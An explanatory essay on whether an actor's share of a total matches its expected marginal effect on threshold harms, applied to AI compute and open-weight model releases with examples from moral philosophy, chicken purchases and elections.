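# One actor's expected effect on AI risks that depend on a threshold

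## What does it mean for one actor to make a difference to a threshold risk?

A threshold risk is a risk of harm that occurs only when some total reaches a certain level. For example, when many people fish a lake, the stock recovers from a moderate catch every year but collapses when the total catch passes a level that nobody knows in advance.

Some harms from artificial intelligence may work in the same way. The total could be the amount of compute, or processing capacity, that companies use to train and run AI models, or it could be the capability of the best model that anyone can download for free. Whether such thresholds exist, and at what level, is largely guesswork. If they do exist, it is hard to say how much of the expected harm any one actor adds, because many actors move the total at once.

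Two decisions illustrate the difficulty. A developer must decide whether to publish the weights of a model it has trained, which are the learned parameters needed to run it. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, nobody can recall weights after their release. The developer says that its part is small because other models are already available. A company deciding whether to buy more compute says the same about its own part, because others hold much more compute.

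Some AI companies now use this kind of reasoning in their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the leading AI companies increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, and that some have begun to use competitors' models as the baseline.

But "small" can mean either that the actor supplies a small fraction of the total or that the world would have been much the same had the actor held back, and an actor can be small in one sense while being very large in the other.

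### Two ways to measure one actor's part

Let x be the actor's contribution, R everyone else's, and S = R + x the total. The actor's share is x/S. Harm of size H occurs if S is at least the threshold T, and no harm occurs otherwise. Philosophers usually count people rather than measure amounts. Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, for example, defines a triggering case as one with a number k such that the outcome is worse if at least k people do a certain thing than if fewer do. Amounts suit AI better because the actors differ so much in size.

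The marginal effect of an act is the harm with the act minus the harm without it. An actor is pivotal if the harm occurs and would not have occurred without that actor's contribution. It doesn't matter who contributes last. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, the order depends equally on every one of them, not just the 25th. If 67 people buy one, no single purchase affects how many he orders. Even without the 50th customer, he would have sold 66 chickens and ordered 50 more.

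Actors seldom know T, and they may not know R either, but they can use an expected effect, which is the sum of the possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) gives a simple example: an act with a 50% chance of saving twenty lives and a 20% chance of losing five has an expected value of 10 − 1, or nine lives. The probabilities are the ones the actor's evidence supports at the time of the decision.

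For a threshold harm the sum is short. If T is at or below R, the others cause the harm by themselves and the actor's effect is zero. If T is above R + x, no harm occurs at all, and the effect is again zero. Only the gap between those two levels counts:

Expected marginal effect = H × P(R < T ≤ R + x)

P stands for "the probability that". The formula assumes that R stays the same whatever the actor does. If a rival would buy the chips that the company doesn't, then R is higher when the company abstains, and the gap shrinks or disappears.

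The rival measure credits each actor with its fraction of whatever the group brings about. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, named it the Share-of-the-Total View, and rejected it. Applied to a threshold harm it gives:

Share-of-the-total figure = H × (x/S) × P(T ≤ S)

Suppose that others hold 90 units of compute and the company adds 10, bringing the total to 100. The company's share is 10% wherever the threshold lies, but its marginal effect depends only on where the threshold lies.

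| Threshold | Others alone (90) | With the company (100) | Marginal effect | Company's share | Harm on the share-of-the-total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | harm | harm | none | 10% | one tenth of H |
| 95 | no harm | harm | all of H | 10% | one tenth of H |
| 120 | no harm | no harm | none | 10% | none, as no harm occurs |

Now suppose the company doesn't know which of the three thresholds is the real one. If it thinks them equally likely, its expected marginal effect is a third of H, but the share-of-the-total figure is a tenth of two thirds, or about 7% of H, which is too low by a factor of five. If instead it is 90% sure that the threshold is 80 and gives only 1% to 95, its expected marginal effect is 1% of H, but the share-of-the-total figure is 9.1%, which is about nine times too high. Because the error can go either way, the company can't correct for it by always rounding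 its share up or down. The two figures do agree under some kinds of uncertainty. The blog post *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) gives the argument in one line: a 1/N chance of affecting N chickens is, in expectation, one chicken.

### The case against shares

Kagan argues against using shares to explain why it is wrong to join in a collectively harmful practice. On the share view, if n polluters together cause a great harm, each is responsible for 1/n of it. He calls this bookkeeping, and his main objection is that being part of a group that brings about a bad result does not imply that one's own act had that result, or any result. A share depends only on the size of the group and the size of the outcome. A consequentialist judges acts by the difference they make, and so needs to know what would have happened if one member had not taken part, which cannot be worked out from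 a share.

He adds that shares lead to bad decisions, as Parfit's rescue cases show. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. In the First Rescue Mission, four people are ready to do this, and a fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. Joining would give the fifth person a share of twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the miners will live in any case, so if the fifth person joins, ten people die who could have been saved. In the Second Rescue Mission, only four people are available, and each could instead save fifty lives elsewhere. Staying now gives each person a share of twenty-five lives, which looks worse than fifty, but if one of them leaves to save the fifty, the hundred miners die.

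The two Rescue Missions correspond to the rows for 80 and 95 in the table, with lives saved in place of harm done. The First Rescue Mission would have succeeded without the fifth person, so the share overstates the contribution. In the second, the rescue would have failed if anyone had been missing, and the share leaves out three quarters of what each person's presence achieves.

Parfit also tried to repair the view. He suggested taking the share of a person who joins a group and adding the change that joining makes to everyone else's shares. The company's own share of the harm is H/10 whether the threshold is 80 or 95. With the threshold at 80, its purchase lowers the others' combined share from H to nine tenths of H, so the corrected figure is zero. With the threshold at 95, the purchase raises the others' combined share from zero to nine tenths of H, so the corrected figure is H. The repaired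 view gives the right answers because the corrected share is the same as the marginal effect. Parfit concluded that one may as well drop the shares and compare the two outcomes directly.

Shares do add up to the whole, unlike marginal effects. Suppose the other 90 units belong to nine companies with 10 each. With the threshold at 95, all ten companies are pivotal, each has a marginal effect of H, and the effects sum to ten times the harm that occurred. With the threshold at 80, none is pivotal and the effects sum to zero, even though the harm occurred and three companies could have prevented it by holding back. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives an everyday example, a debate that one speaker wins by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and both of those judges can each say that the victory depended on them.

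This is double counting for some purposes. A court dividing a bill for damages, for example, needs shares that sum to the bill. But the company is deciding whether to buy, so it only needs to compare what happens if it buys with what happens if it doesn't. The effects that different actors calculate this way don't have to sum to the total harm.

### Deciding what to do and deciding whom to blame

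Much of the appeal of shares probably comes from concern about blame. It seems wrong that ten companies could together cause a disaster and each have a marginal effect of zero. In Parfit's starker example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal, so neither shooter made the victim's death more certain. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

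By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. In a draft from that year, he holds that, judged by actual effects, the two acted wrongly together but neither acted wrongly individually. What each deserves depends instead on what each intended and tried to do. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer. Each is then fully to blame even though each one's marginal effect is zero. People can also be blameless when their actions have terrible effects. Parfit mentions Hitler's parents, who could not have foreseen the consequences of having a child and whom nobody blames for it.

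So if a company finds out that its purchase would change nothing, it has learned something about its options but not much about how anyone should judge it. Lawyers and philosophers have methods for dividing responsibility among the contributors to a harm that would have happened anyway. Shares may have a place in those methods, but they are a poor guide to whether to make the purchase.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes AI developers on moral grounds for excusing themselves by pointing to their rivals. In its example, a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and its staff learn of another laboratory that is just as careless. The post argues that this obviously does not make their own conduct acceptable. That is right, and the laboratory's marginal effect is enough to show it without a theory of blame. If the two chances are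 independent, the monthly risk is 1% with one laboratory and 1.99% with both, so each laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points to the risk from the other, almost as much as it would add alone. The laboratories differ from the company with 10 units of compute in how their contributions combine.

### Sums, maxima and separate chances

Economists met this issue when studying public goods, such as defences that protect a whole community. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists had traditionally taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what individuals provide, but that other rules are possible. These include a best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts, and a weakest-link rule, where only the smallest counts. The cases that matter most for AI risks are the sum, the maximum, and the pattern of the two laboratories, in which there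 is no common total and each actor separately might cause a disaster.

Compute is the natural example of a quantity that adds up across actors. If a danger depends on the total processing capacity running worldwide, then 90 units and 10 units make 100, and both formulas above apply unchanged.

Published models are different. If 90 and 10 are the capability scores of two free models, a would-be attacker who downloads both still has nothing better than the 90. If the threshold is 95, the weaker release does not bring it closer, and "10% of the total" does not correspond to any capability that someone could use. For this kind of harm, the developer should compare its model with the best one already available. If M is the capability level of that best model and c is the level of the new one, the expected marginal effect is H × P(M < T ≤ c) when c is above M, and zero otherwise.

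Risk assessments already tend to take this approach. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal when a model replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared it with three open-weight models already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to assess whether it advanced the frontier of biological and cyber capabilities. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. In the formula, ten releases that each raise the best available level by one point take it from M to M + 10, as a single ten-point release would, and the chance that the threshold lies in that range is the same either way.

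There is no threshold to locate when each actor has a separate chance of causing the harm. Kagan notes the contrast in passing: if each person has a fixed chance of triggering the bad result regardless of what others do, the size of the group is irrelevant, and only the person who triggers it makes a difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to AI companies. Even if all of them meant well, having more companies act on imperfect knowledge and without coordination would raise the odds that one of them makes a catastrophic error.

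If one more developer has a chance p of causing the disaster, and the others together have an independent chance q, the additional developer raises the overall risk by p × (1 − q). If ten developers each have a 1% chance, the total risk is about 9.6%, and the tenth developer adds about 0.91 percentage points of it. An equal share, 0.96 points, is a decent approximation. If each has a 50% chance, the tenth developer adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, because the other nine have already made disaster almost certain. An equal share would then be almost ten points, which greatly overstates the tenth developer's effect.

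One decision can fall under more than one of these rules. A release that doesn't raise the best available capability may still have weaker safeguards or reach people who would not have used the earlier models, and each additional user with bad intentions adds a separate chance of harm. A developer who argues that better models are already available has addressed the maximum capability but not these separate chances.

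## When does an actor's expected effect match its share of the total?

Kagan rejected using shares to measure one person's effect, but his alternative calculation often gives the same number. A shopper who buys a chicken has a small chance of causing a large harm, and multiplying the chance by the harm gives about one dead chicken. Dividing the number of chickens the farm kills by the number the shop sells gives the same answer. In such cases, philosophers say that the expected effect of an act equals the average effect of all acts like it.

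That is true of a butcher's orders under fairly mild conditions, but a catastrophe that can happen only once rarely meets those conditions. An actor therefore can't always use its share of the total as a shortcut for estimating its expected effect.

### One chicken bought, one chicken killed

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) finds essentially the same argument in Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Kagan, and disputes it because people often know too much about supply chains for it to work. In his 1980 version, Singer supposed that the poultry industry responds only to large groups of vegetarians, and he judged a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds to be as good as the certainty of saving ten. Allan Gibbard had reasoned in much the same way in 1971 about people overusing a strained gas supply.

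Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, imagines 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year, and an industry that cuts production only when another 10,000 of them give up chicken. Each group of 10,000 spares 250,000 birds a year. One person who gives up chicken therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds, which is worth the same as sparing for certain the 25 that person would have eaten. Norcross admits that the figure of 10,000 is a guess and says that it doesn't matter. If the industry responded only to groups of a million, the chance would be a hundred times smaller and the number of birds a hundred times larger.

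The multiplication works only if very small chances count at their full value. Parfit defends this with the example of a nuclear engineer. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But suppose that each day, every component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many reactors and many components, engineers who ignored such chances would cause one fairly soon.

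Kagan gives the most detailed account of the mechanism, using the example of a butcher who orders 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. If a light over the counter stayed green until 24 chickens had sold and then turned yellow, a customer who saw green could buy without affecting the order, while one who saw yellow would know that buying would make the farm raise and kill another 25. Real counters have no such light, so each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one expected death.

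Kagan then corrects this account. As the days with 25 and 67 buyers showed, a customer's place in the queue doesn't matter. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total number of buyers is an exact multiple of 25. Without other information, the chance of that is 1 in 25, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one death.

The correction changes who has an effect and when, but not the expected effect. Every purchase affects the butcher's order on a few days, and none does on the rest. Suppose a customer buys one chicken a day for 25 days, and the number of other buyers takes each value from 50 to 74 once. On 24 of those days, her purchase changes nothing. On the day with 74 other buyers, she brings the total to 75 and the butcher orders an extra crate of 25. Over the 25 days, she buys 25 chickens and adds 25 to his orders.

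Norcross also argues that if vegetarianism is spreading, an extra convert brings the next threshold forward even if someone else is the one to reach it. He doesn't put a figure on this, but his other assumptions allow one. If 20,000 people convert each year, the industry passes a threshold every six months, and one extra convert makes each cut in production come 1/20,000 of a year early, or about 26 minutes. That spares 12.5 birds per threshold, or 25 a year, which is the same number as before but without depending on chance. The effect averages out here because the total keeps passing thresholds, whereas in the butcher's shop it did so because of the shopper's ignorance.

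### Why it works for the butcher

In general, suppose the thresholds lie g units apart, each crossing does harm h, and the actor adds x. If the total is equally likely to be anywhere between two thresholds, the actor's chance of crossing one is x/g, and its expected effect is h × x/g. A total of S has crossed about S/g thresholds and done h × S/g of harm. The actor's share of the total is x/S, and that fraction of the harm is also h × x/g.

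The match also holds for large purchases. Someone who buys 60 chickens causes two extra crates of 25 for certain and has a 10 in 25 chance of causing a third, so the expected effect is 2.4 crates, or 60 chickens.

The derivation assumes that thresholds are evenly spaced. If they aren't, an actor's expected effect can differ from its share. Suppose thresholds lie at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, with the same harm h at each. A total of 100 has crossed four of them, so the average harm per unit is 0.04h. If the actor knows only that the total is between 80 and 160, one more unit has a 1 in 80 chance of crossing the next threshold. Its expected harm is therefore 0.0125h, less than a third of the average. The two differ because the share averages over every gap the total has passed, whereas the actor's chance of crossing a threshold depends only on the gap the total is in now.

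The argument also works only if the harm at each threshold is proportional to the gap since the previous one. Kagan has a good reason to expect this of a butcher, who would run out if he ordered fewer chickens than he sold and would have to throw away rotting stock if he ordered more. His orders therefore roughly match the sales that prompted them. Other thresholds may not work this way, because the match depends on how shops restock.

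Finally, the actor must have no information about where the total stands between thresholds. Kagan imagines being given proof that chicken orders go out at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. His expected effect is then zero. If the proof had shown that 74 others would buy one, his expected effect would have been 25 chickens.

With recurring thresholds, a little uncertainty is enough to satisfy this condition. Suppose the number of other buyers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so it falls within 15 of its average on about two days in three. The chance that one more purchase completes a crate then stays between 3.9% and 4.1%, whatever the average is. A customer could know the shop's trade quite well and still have to use 1 in 25 as the chance. If the standard deviation is only 3, the chance can be anything from practically zero to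 about 13%, depending on how the average compares with the nearest multiple of 25.

Hedden, who defends the argument, points out that it requires ignorance of the distance between the total and the threshold. Someone with no idea how many chickens people will buy or where the thresholds lie could still have reason to think that the total is far from any threshold, for instance if producers deliberately keep it there. Hedden doubts that this happens in chicken farming, where many producers act independently and none controls total output.

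He also notes that Kagan's moral conclusion could hold even if the expected effect doesn't closely match the average effect. If the suffering of one factory-farmed chicken outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, it is wrong to buy one even when the purchase adds only 0.01 of a chicken to production. But a hundredfold error is too large for someone who wants to know how much expected harm an act adds, rather than just whether it is wrong.

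### One threshold and one catastrophe

Kagan puts the overfished lake in the same category as the butcher's shop, but the lake collapses only once. The villagers lose the same fishery whether the threshold is 100 extra fish or 1,000. A higher threshold makes each fish caught less likely to cause the collapse without making the collapse worse, so the expected harm from each fish is smaller.

For cases with a single trigger, Kagan gives each of n people a 1/n chance of being the one who brings about the bad result. Each person's expected effect is then 1/n of the whole harm, the same share he had dismissed as bookkeeping. The formula assumes that one person in the queue sets off the result, a simple picture that Kagan goes on to correct for the butcher. When the result depends on the size of the group, a person who takes one fish is pivotal only if everyone else together stops exactly one fish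 short. Budolfson objects that there is no general reason why the chance of that should be 1/n.

An actor's expected effect sometimes matches its share of the total. Suppose 40 villagers each take one extra fish, and the fish stock collapses if the number of extra fish taken reaches a breaking point somewhere from 1 to 40. The collapse is then certain, and each villager's share of it is 1/40. But a single villager's choice changes the outcome only if the breaking point is exactly 40. If the breaking point is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40, the chance of that is 1 in 40, which matches the villager's share. If it is equally likely to be any number from 31 to 40, the chance is 1 in 10, and if it lies somewhere from 1 to 20, the chance is zero.

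Elections also have a single threshold. For Parfit, a voter's chance of changing the result depends on how close the race is, and he doesn't estimate it by dividing by the number of voters. He cites an estimate of about one in a hundred million for a vote in a large American state that could go either way, and he warns against assuming that every pattern of votes is equally likely.

### A test for a single threshold

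The comparison can be made exact. Let F(S) be the probability that the threshold T is at or below S, which is the probability that a total of S causes the harm. Let f(S) be the density at S, meaning the rate at which that probability rises with each further unit. The two earlier formulas then become:

Expected marginal effect = H × [F(S) − F(S − x)], which is close to H × x × f(S) when x is small

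Share-of-the-total figure = H × (x/S) × F(S)

Dividing the first by the second gives, for a small contribution:

Expected marginal effect / share-of-the-total figure = S × f(S) / F(S)

The harm and the contribution both cancel, leaving a comparison between f(S), the risk added by the latest unit, and F(S)/S, the average risk per unit so far. On a graph of F, these are the slope of the curve at S and the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point on the curve.

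Economists call this ratio an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the probability of harm rises when the total rises by 1%. An actor's share of the total matches its expected effect only when a 1% larger total raises that probability by 1% of its current value, for example from 20% to 20.2%. If the elasticity is 3, the actor's effect is three times what its share suggests, and if it is 0.2, the effect is one fifth of what the share suggests.

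The ratio does not depend on the actor's beliefs about levels above S, or on doubt about whether a threshold exists. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that one exists should divide both figures by ten, which leaves the ratio unchanged. People who disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is can therefore still agree on whether shares exaggerate one actor's part in it.

The same algebra shows how to use an actor's relative size correctly. For a small contribution, the expected marginal effect is the actor's percentage share of the total multiplied by the number of percentage points that a 1% larger total would add to the probability of harm. The share view instead multiplies the same share by the whole probability of harm, most of which may not depend on the actor.

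### Three sets of beliefs about the threshold

In the examples below, the company again adds 10 units of compute to the 90 that others hold, and only its beliefs about T differ. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real threshold. They are probabilities of harm, so multiplying them by H gives the expected harm.

| Belief about the threshold | Harm with 90 units | Harm with 100 units | Added by the company | Company's share | S × f(S) / F(S) |
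|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Log-uniform from 1 to 1,000 | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.22 |
| Normal, mean 105, standard deviation 5 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.016 | 30.5 |

Under the uniform belief, the threshold is equally likely to be at any level up to 1,000. Every unit therefore adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, and a company with a tenth of the units accounts for a tenth of the risk. This match depends on the range starting at zero. If the company is sure that the first 50 units are harmless and spreads its belief evenly from 50 to 1,000, its purchase adds 0.0105 to the risk, while its proportional share of the total risk is 0.0053, half as much. The two measures agree at every total only if the probability rises in a straight line from the first unit. That is implausible for fishing in a full lake,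 where the first fish caught is less likely to ruin the lake than the thousandth.

The log-uniform belief gives every doubling of the total the same chance of reaching the threshold, here about 10%. It suits someone who doesn't know even the threshold's order of magnitude. The LessWrong post *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* recommends it as a rough model for research problems that are solved only after some unknown amount of work, so these problems also have a single threshold. The post's working test for this degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range should hold more than about 30% of the probability. The example comes close, with a third of the probability in each tenfold range.

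Going from 90 to 100 units is only a small part of a doubling, so the company adds little. Most of the probability is at levels between 1 and 90, which the others had already passed. The share view attributes a tenth of that probability to the company as well, so its estimate is more than four times too high. Adding 10 units matters much more when the total is small. An increase from 10 to 20 is a doubling and adds 0.10 to the probability, while an increase from 500 to 510 adds less than 0.003.

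The comparison depends heavily on the bottom of the range, which may be the hardest part to justify. If the company raises the bottom from 1 to 50, its purchase adds 0.035 and its share is 0.023, so the share is too low. For log-uniform beliefs, the two measures agree when the total is about 2.7 times the lowest possible threshold, and above that point the share is too high. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* mentions a related exception, a project that includes a predictable part taking 1,000 units of work. Success is impossible before 1,000 units and may be quite likely soon after, so the log-uniform model can fail badly there.

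Under the normal belief, the company is fairly sure that the threshold is close to 105. The others' 90 units are almost certainly safe on their own, so nearly all the risk at 100 units comes from the company's purchase. The share view assigns nine tenths of this risk to the others' units, so the company's real effect is almost ten times its share figure.

The test gives 30.5 here because it measures the effect of the last small addition, and the risk rises steeply between 90 and 100. Buying a single unit, which raises the total from 99 to 100, would add 0.044 to the probability of harm, compared with a share figure of 0.0016. Larger contributions include some units that add less risk, which lowers the ratio. No actor can add more than the whole probability of harm, so the share can understate an actor's effect by a factor of at most S/x, which is ten for this company. The share can overstate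 the effect by any factor, since an actor's effect can be zero while its share is large.

### Uncertainty about the others, and evidence from their record

So far R has been a known 90, but the company may be unsure how much the others will hold. Only the distance between R and T matters, so uncertainty about either one widens the range of possible distances. Suppose the company keeps the normal belief about T and expects R to be 90 with a standard deviation of 12. Its purchase then adds about 0.23 to the probability of harm, compared with 0.157 when R is certain, because the others may well come closer to the threshold than 90. The share figure is about 0.03. In the butcher example, similar uncertainty about the other customers made the expected effect equal the average. Here a sevenfold gap remains, because there is no series of thresholds to average over.

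The company may also be able to learn from the others' record. All three beliefs in the table allow that 90 units may be enough to cause the harm, and under the log-uniform belief this is more likely than not. If the 90 units are already running and the harm has not appeared, though it would have by now if they were enough, the company can rule out every threshold up to 90. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* makes the same adjustment for research. Once people have spent some amount of work without success, it removes the probability below that amount and scales up the rest to sum to one.

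After this adjustment, the company's purchase adds 0.011 under the uniform belief, 0.044 under the log-uniform and 0.158 under the normal. Its share figure is now exactly a tenth of its effect in each case, because all the remaining risk at 100 units comes from the last 10. Under the log-uniform belief, the share figure was more than four times the effect before the adjustment, although the company buys the same 10 units and holds 10% of the total in both cases.

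The adjustment is valid only if crossing the threshold would have produced a visible result. The post makes a similar assumption about research, that people would recognize success if they had achieved it. Fish stocks, by contrast, can shrink for years before anyone notices, and during those years a good catch is weak evidence that the total is still safe. The company also can't make the adjustment if all the companies are deciding at once about next year's purchases, because R is then a forecast and there is no safety record for units that nobody has bought yet.

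## What changes when the actor knows where the threshold lies?

The butcher's customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order only because she doesn't know how the day's sales will turn out. Most people know something about the total, the threshold or both, and even rough knowledge can move an act's expected effect far from the average. It usually lowers the expected effect, because most totals are not close to crossing a threshold.

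### The T-shirt seller

Budolfson illustrates this with Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. The shirts cost very little to make, so Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month, although for many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. A neighbour buys the rest for about what they cost to make and burns them in his stove. If sales ever passed the precise threshold of 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 shirts the next month, 5,000 more than usual.

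A purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being pivotal to cause one extra shirt in expectation, and it is pivotal only if exactly 18,000 other people buy. Budolfson judges the chance to be so much lower than that that the expected effect is essentially zero. He gives no figure, but a rough one can be calculated. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, about 95% of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 sales is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is 0.00000006 of a shirt.

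Richard's unsold shirts are a buffer, slack that absorbs small changes in demand before production responds. Budolfson thinks the meat trade has buffers at every stage. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat for dog food or animal feed. When conditions are bad, many ranchers feed their cattle less instead of breeding fewer, and those who lease public grazing land tend to raise as many animals as their permits allow. For Budolfson, the buffers' reliability matters more than their size. If a buyer can be sure there is some slack at each stage, the chance that one purchase will affect production soon becomes tiny as the number of stages grows.

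A buffer can make the expected effect of one unit smaller than the average effect in two ways. It can keep the total away from the threshold, as Richard's surplus does, so that if thresholds are *n* units apart, the chance that one more unit crosses one is far below 1/*n*. It can also reduce the effect of a crossing. Budolfson argues that even if one purchase did raise the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would not breed nearly enough extra animals to make up for how unlikely that price rise was.

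An actor needs quite good information to get a result as extreme as Richard's. In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens when he has sold 23. The number his other customers buy follows the sum of two twelve-sided dice, so one more purchase matters only if they buy exactly 22. That happens on 3 of the 144 possible rolls, or about 1 in 48, so the expected harm of the purchase is about half a chicken. Michaelson nevertheless calls such days exceedingly rare and concludes that the expected harm is far less than one chicken.

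### Do buffers remove thresholds or move them?

Hedden replies that a buffer moves thresholds further apart rather than removing them, so a purchase is less likely to cross one but has a larger effect when it does. Kagan had already allowed for widely spaced thresholds. If the effect of each crossing grows in proportion to the gap between thresholds, the expected effect is the same as without the buffer.

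Budolfson denies that the jumps grow in proportion, and cites the ranchers as evidence. Hedden replies that the ranchers show only that output is steady in the short run. Lower profits this year leave a rancher with less money to spend on cattle next year. They may also deter newcomers or persuade someone to switch to sheep. One purchase is very unlikely to have any of these effects, but they could be large, and a consequentialist has to count them.

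This reply depends on producers caring about money at some point. Michaelson describes a billionaire who tortures and kills as many chickens as he can for pleasure, and sells the carcasses as a by-product. Demand has no effect on how many he raises, so there is no threshold for a buffer to move. Real farms are somewhere between this man and a supplier who raises one chicken per order, and determining where requires evidence about farms.

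Hedden also argues that people buying chicken know less than Budolfson tells us in the T-shirt case, where he gives the sales record and the exact level at which Richard prints more. Someone buying a chicken knows that there are buffers, but not where the thresholds are as a result or how much everyone else will buy. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds for long-run production. He thinks that, given this ignorance, the expected effect of buying one chicken is still about one chicken.

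As the last section described, Hedden concedes that ignorance of demand and of the thresholds is not enough if someone deliberately keeps the two far apart. Richard's customers would be in that position if they knew only that he always prints plenty. Hedden sees little reason to expect such an arrangement among many independent chicken farmers. He seems to be right, but this is an empirical question, and the answer could be different for an industry with one dominant producer.

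Aylsworth and Pham (2020) argue in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence* that threshold reasoning can't rescue act consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong according to its consequences alone. They adapt Norcross's thought experiment about a chocolate mousse whose flavouring comes from tortured puppies. If the restaurant tortures one puppy for every ten orders, a customer has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the torture, and Aylsworth and Pham accept that this risk probably outweighs the pleasure of eating the mousse. If it tortures one puppy for every 100,000 orders, the risk is about the same as an average American driver's risk of killing someone in the coming month, which people accept all the time.

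They also model a restaurant that slaughters its own cattle. A steer yields 570 pounds of beef, or 4,560 two-ounce burgers, so with no waste each burger has a 1 in 4,560 chance of adding a steer. A man who eats one every Friday for thirty years would eat about 1,560 burgers and have a roughly 30% chance of adding at least one steer. Their claim that he is highly unlikely ever to make a difference to a single steer is therefore too strong.

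In both examples, the expected effect still equals the average effect, which is 1/100,000 of a puppy for the second mousse and 1/4,560 of a steer for a burger. The average is small because one animal serves so many customers. The burger model assumes, as Kagan does, that the customer has no idea how many others will buy. So Aylsworth and Pham have a good case against a general rule, based on thresholds, that everyone should be a vegetarian, but they give no reason to think that thresholds make an act's expected effect smaller than the average.

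### What information does to an expected effect

Kagan agrees with Budolfson about a buyer who really does know. In his case of the 66 other buyers, he gets the news in a phone call, and he accepts that a consequentialist then can't object to his buying a chicken, leaving aside the chance that his purchase encourages other people to eat chicken. He says some readers will find this disappointing but consequentialists shouldn't, and he adds that buyers never get such a call in practice.

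Even if the actor learned where the threshold lies, the expected harm would not fall on average. Before he picks up the phone, Kagan expects to cause one death. The callers could report any of 25 remainders, and 24 of them would reduce his expected effect to zero, while the other would raise it to 25 deaths. The average over all the possible calls is still one. Hedden makes a similar, more general point that learning more about the thresholds and other people's choices will probably lower the expected effect, but will raise it in the rare case where the total is right at a threshold.

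The call is valuable because Kagan can act on it. The customer in the last section who shopped on 25 days could skip the one day when 74 other people buy. She would then eat 24 chickens and add nothing to the butcher's orders. If she didn't know which day to skip, she would have to give up all 25 chickens to get the same result.

Knowing where the threshold lies can be enough to make two similar-looking choices very different. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) describes a worker who can help unionize either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organizers. Three other people will volunteer as organizers if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance, and none will if it fails. The night shift needs four organizers, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join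 her.

Whether she joins the day shift or the night shift, that shift has a 50% chance of forming a union, and she would be one of four organizers if it succeeds. On the share-of-the-total view, the choices are therefore equal. But the day shift will have either enough organizers without her or too few even with her, so her expected effect there is zero. On the night shift, she has a 50% chance of being pivotal. People on every side of the debate can agree on this arithmetic. Nye and colleagues add that the strength of a person's reasons to contribute should be proportional to these expected benefits, even if the person explains those reasons in terms of virtue or fairness.

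They side with Hedden in the dispute over buffers. They also hold that in practice nobody can ever be certain the outcome is already settled. That is true but doesn't help much without an estimate of the remaining chance. Richard's customer can't be certain either, yet the expected effect of buying a shirt is still a tiny fraction of a shirt.

### Elections: a known threshold and an uncertain total

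In a two-candidate election, everyone knows that the threshold is half the votes, and polls give some idea of the total. Hedden thinks this makes voting importantly different from buying meat. A vote decides the result if the other votes are tied, so its chance of doing so depends on how probable an exact tie is under the forecast.

Suppose a million other people vote and the forecast for the leading candidate's share follows a bell curve. The table gives the chance that one more vote decides the election, first with rough polls and then with more precise ones.

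| Leader's expected share | Standard deviation of 2 points | Standard deviation of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 52% | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 185,000 |
| 54% | 1 in 370,000 | 1 in 75 million |

When the candidates are expected to tie, more accurate polls double the chance that one vote decides the election. When the leader is expected to get 54%, the same improvement divides that chance by about 200, because a tie goes from unlikely to nearly impossible.

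In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) made estimates of this kind for the 2008 American presidential election, using polls from about a week before the vote. They simulated the election 10,000 times. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need its electoral votes by the chance that the state would be tied if so. A vote in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency. In New York, California and Texas the chance was closer to 1 in a billion, and the national average was 1 in 60 million.

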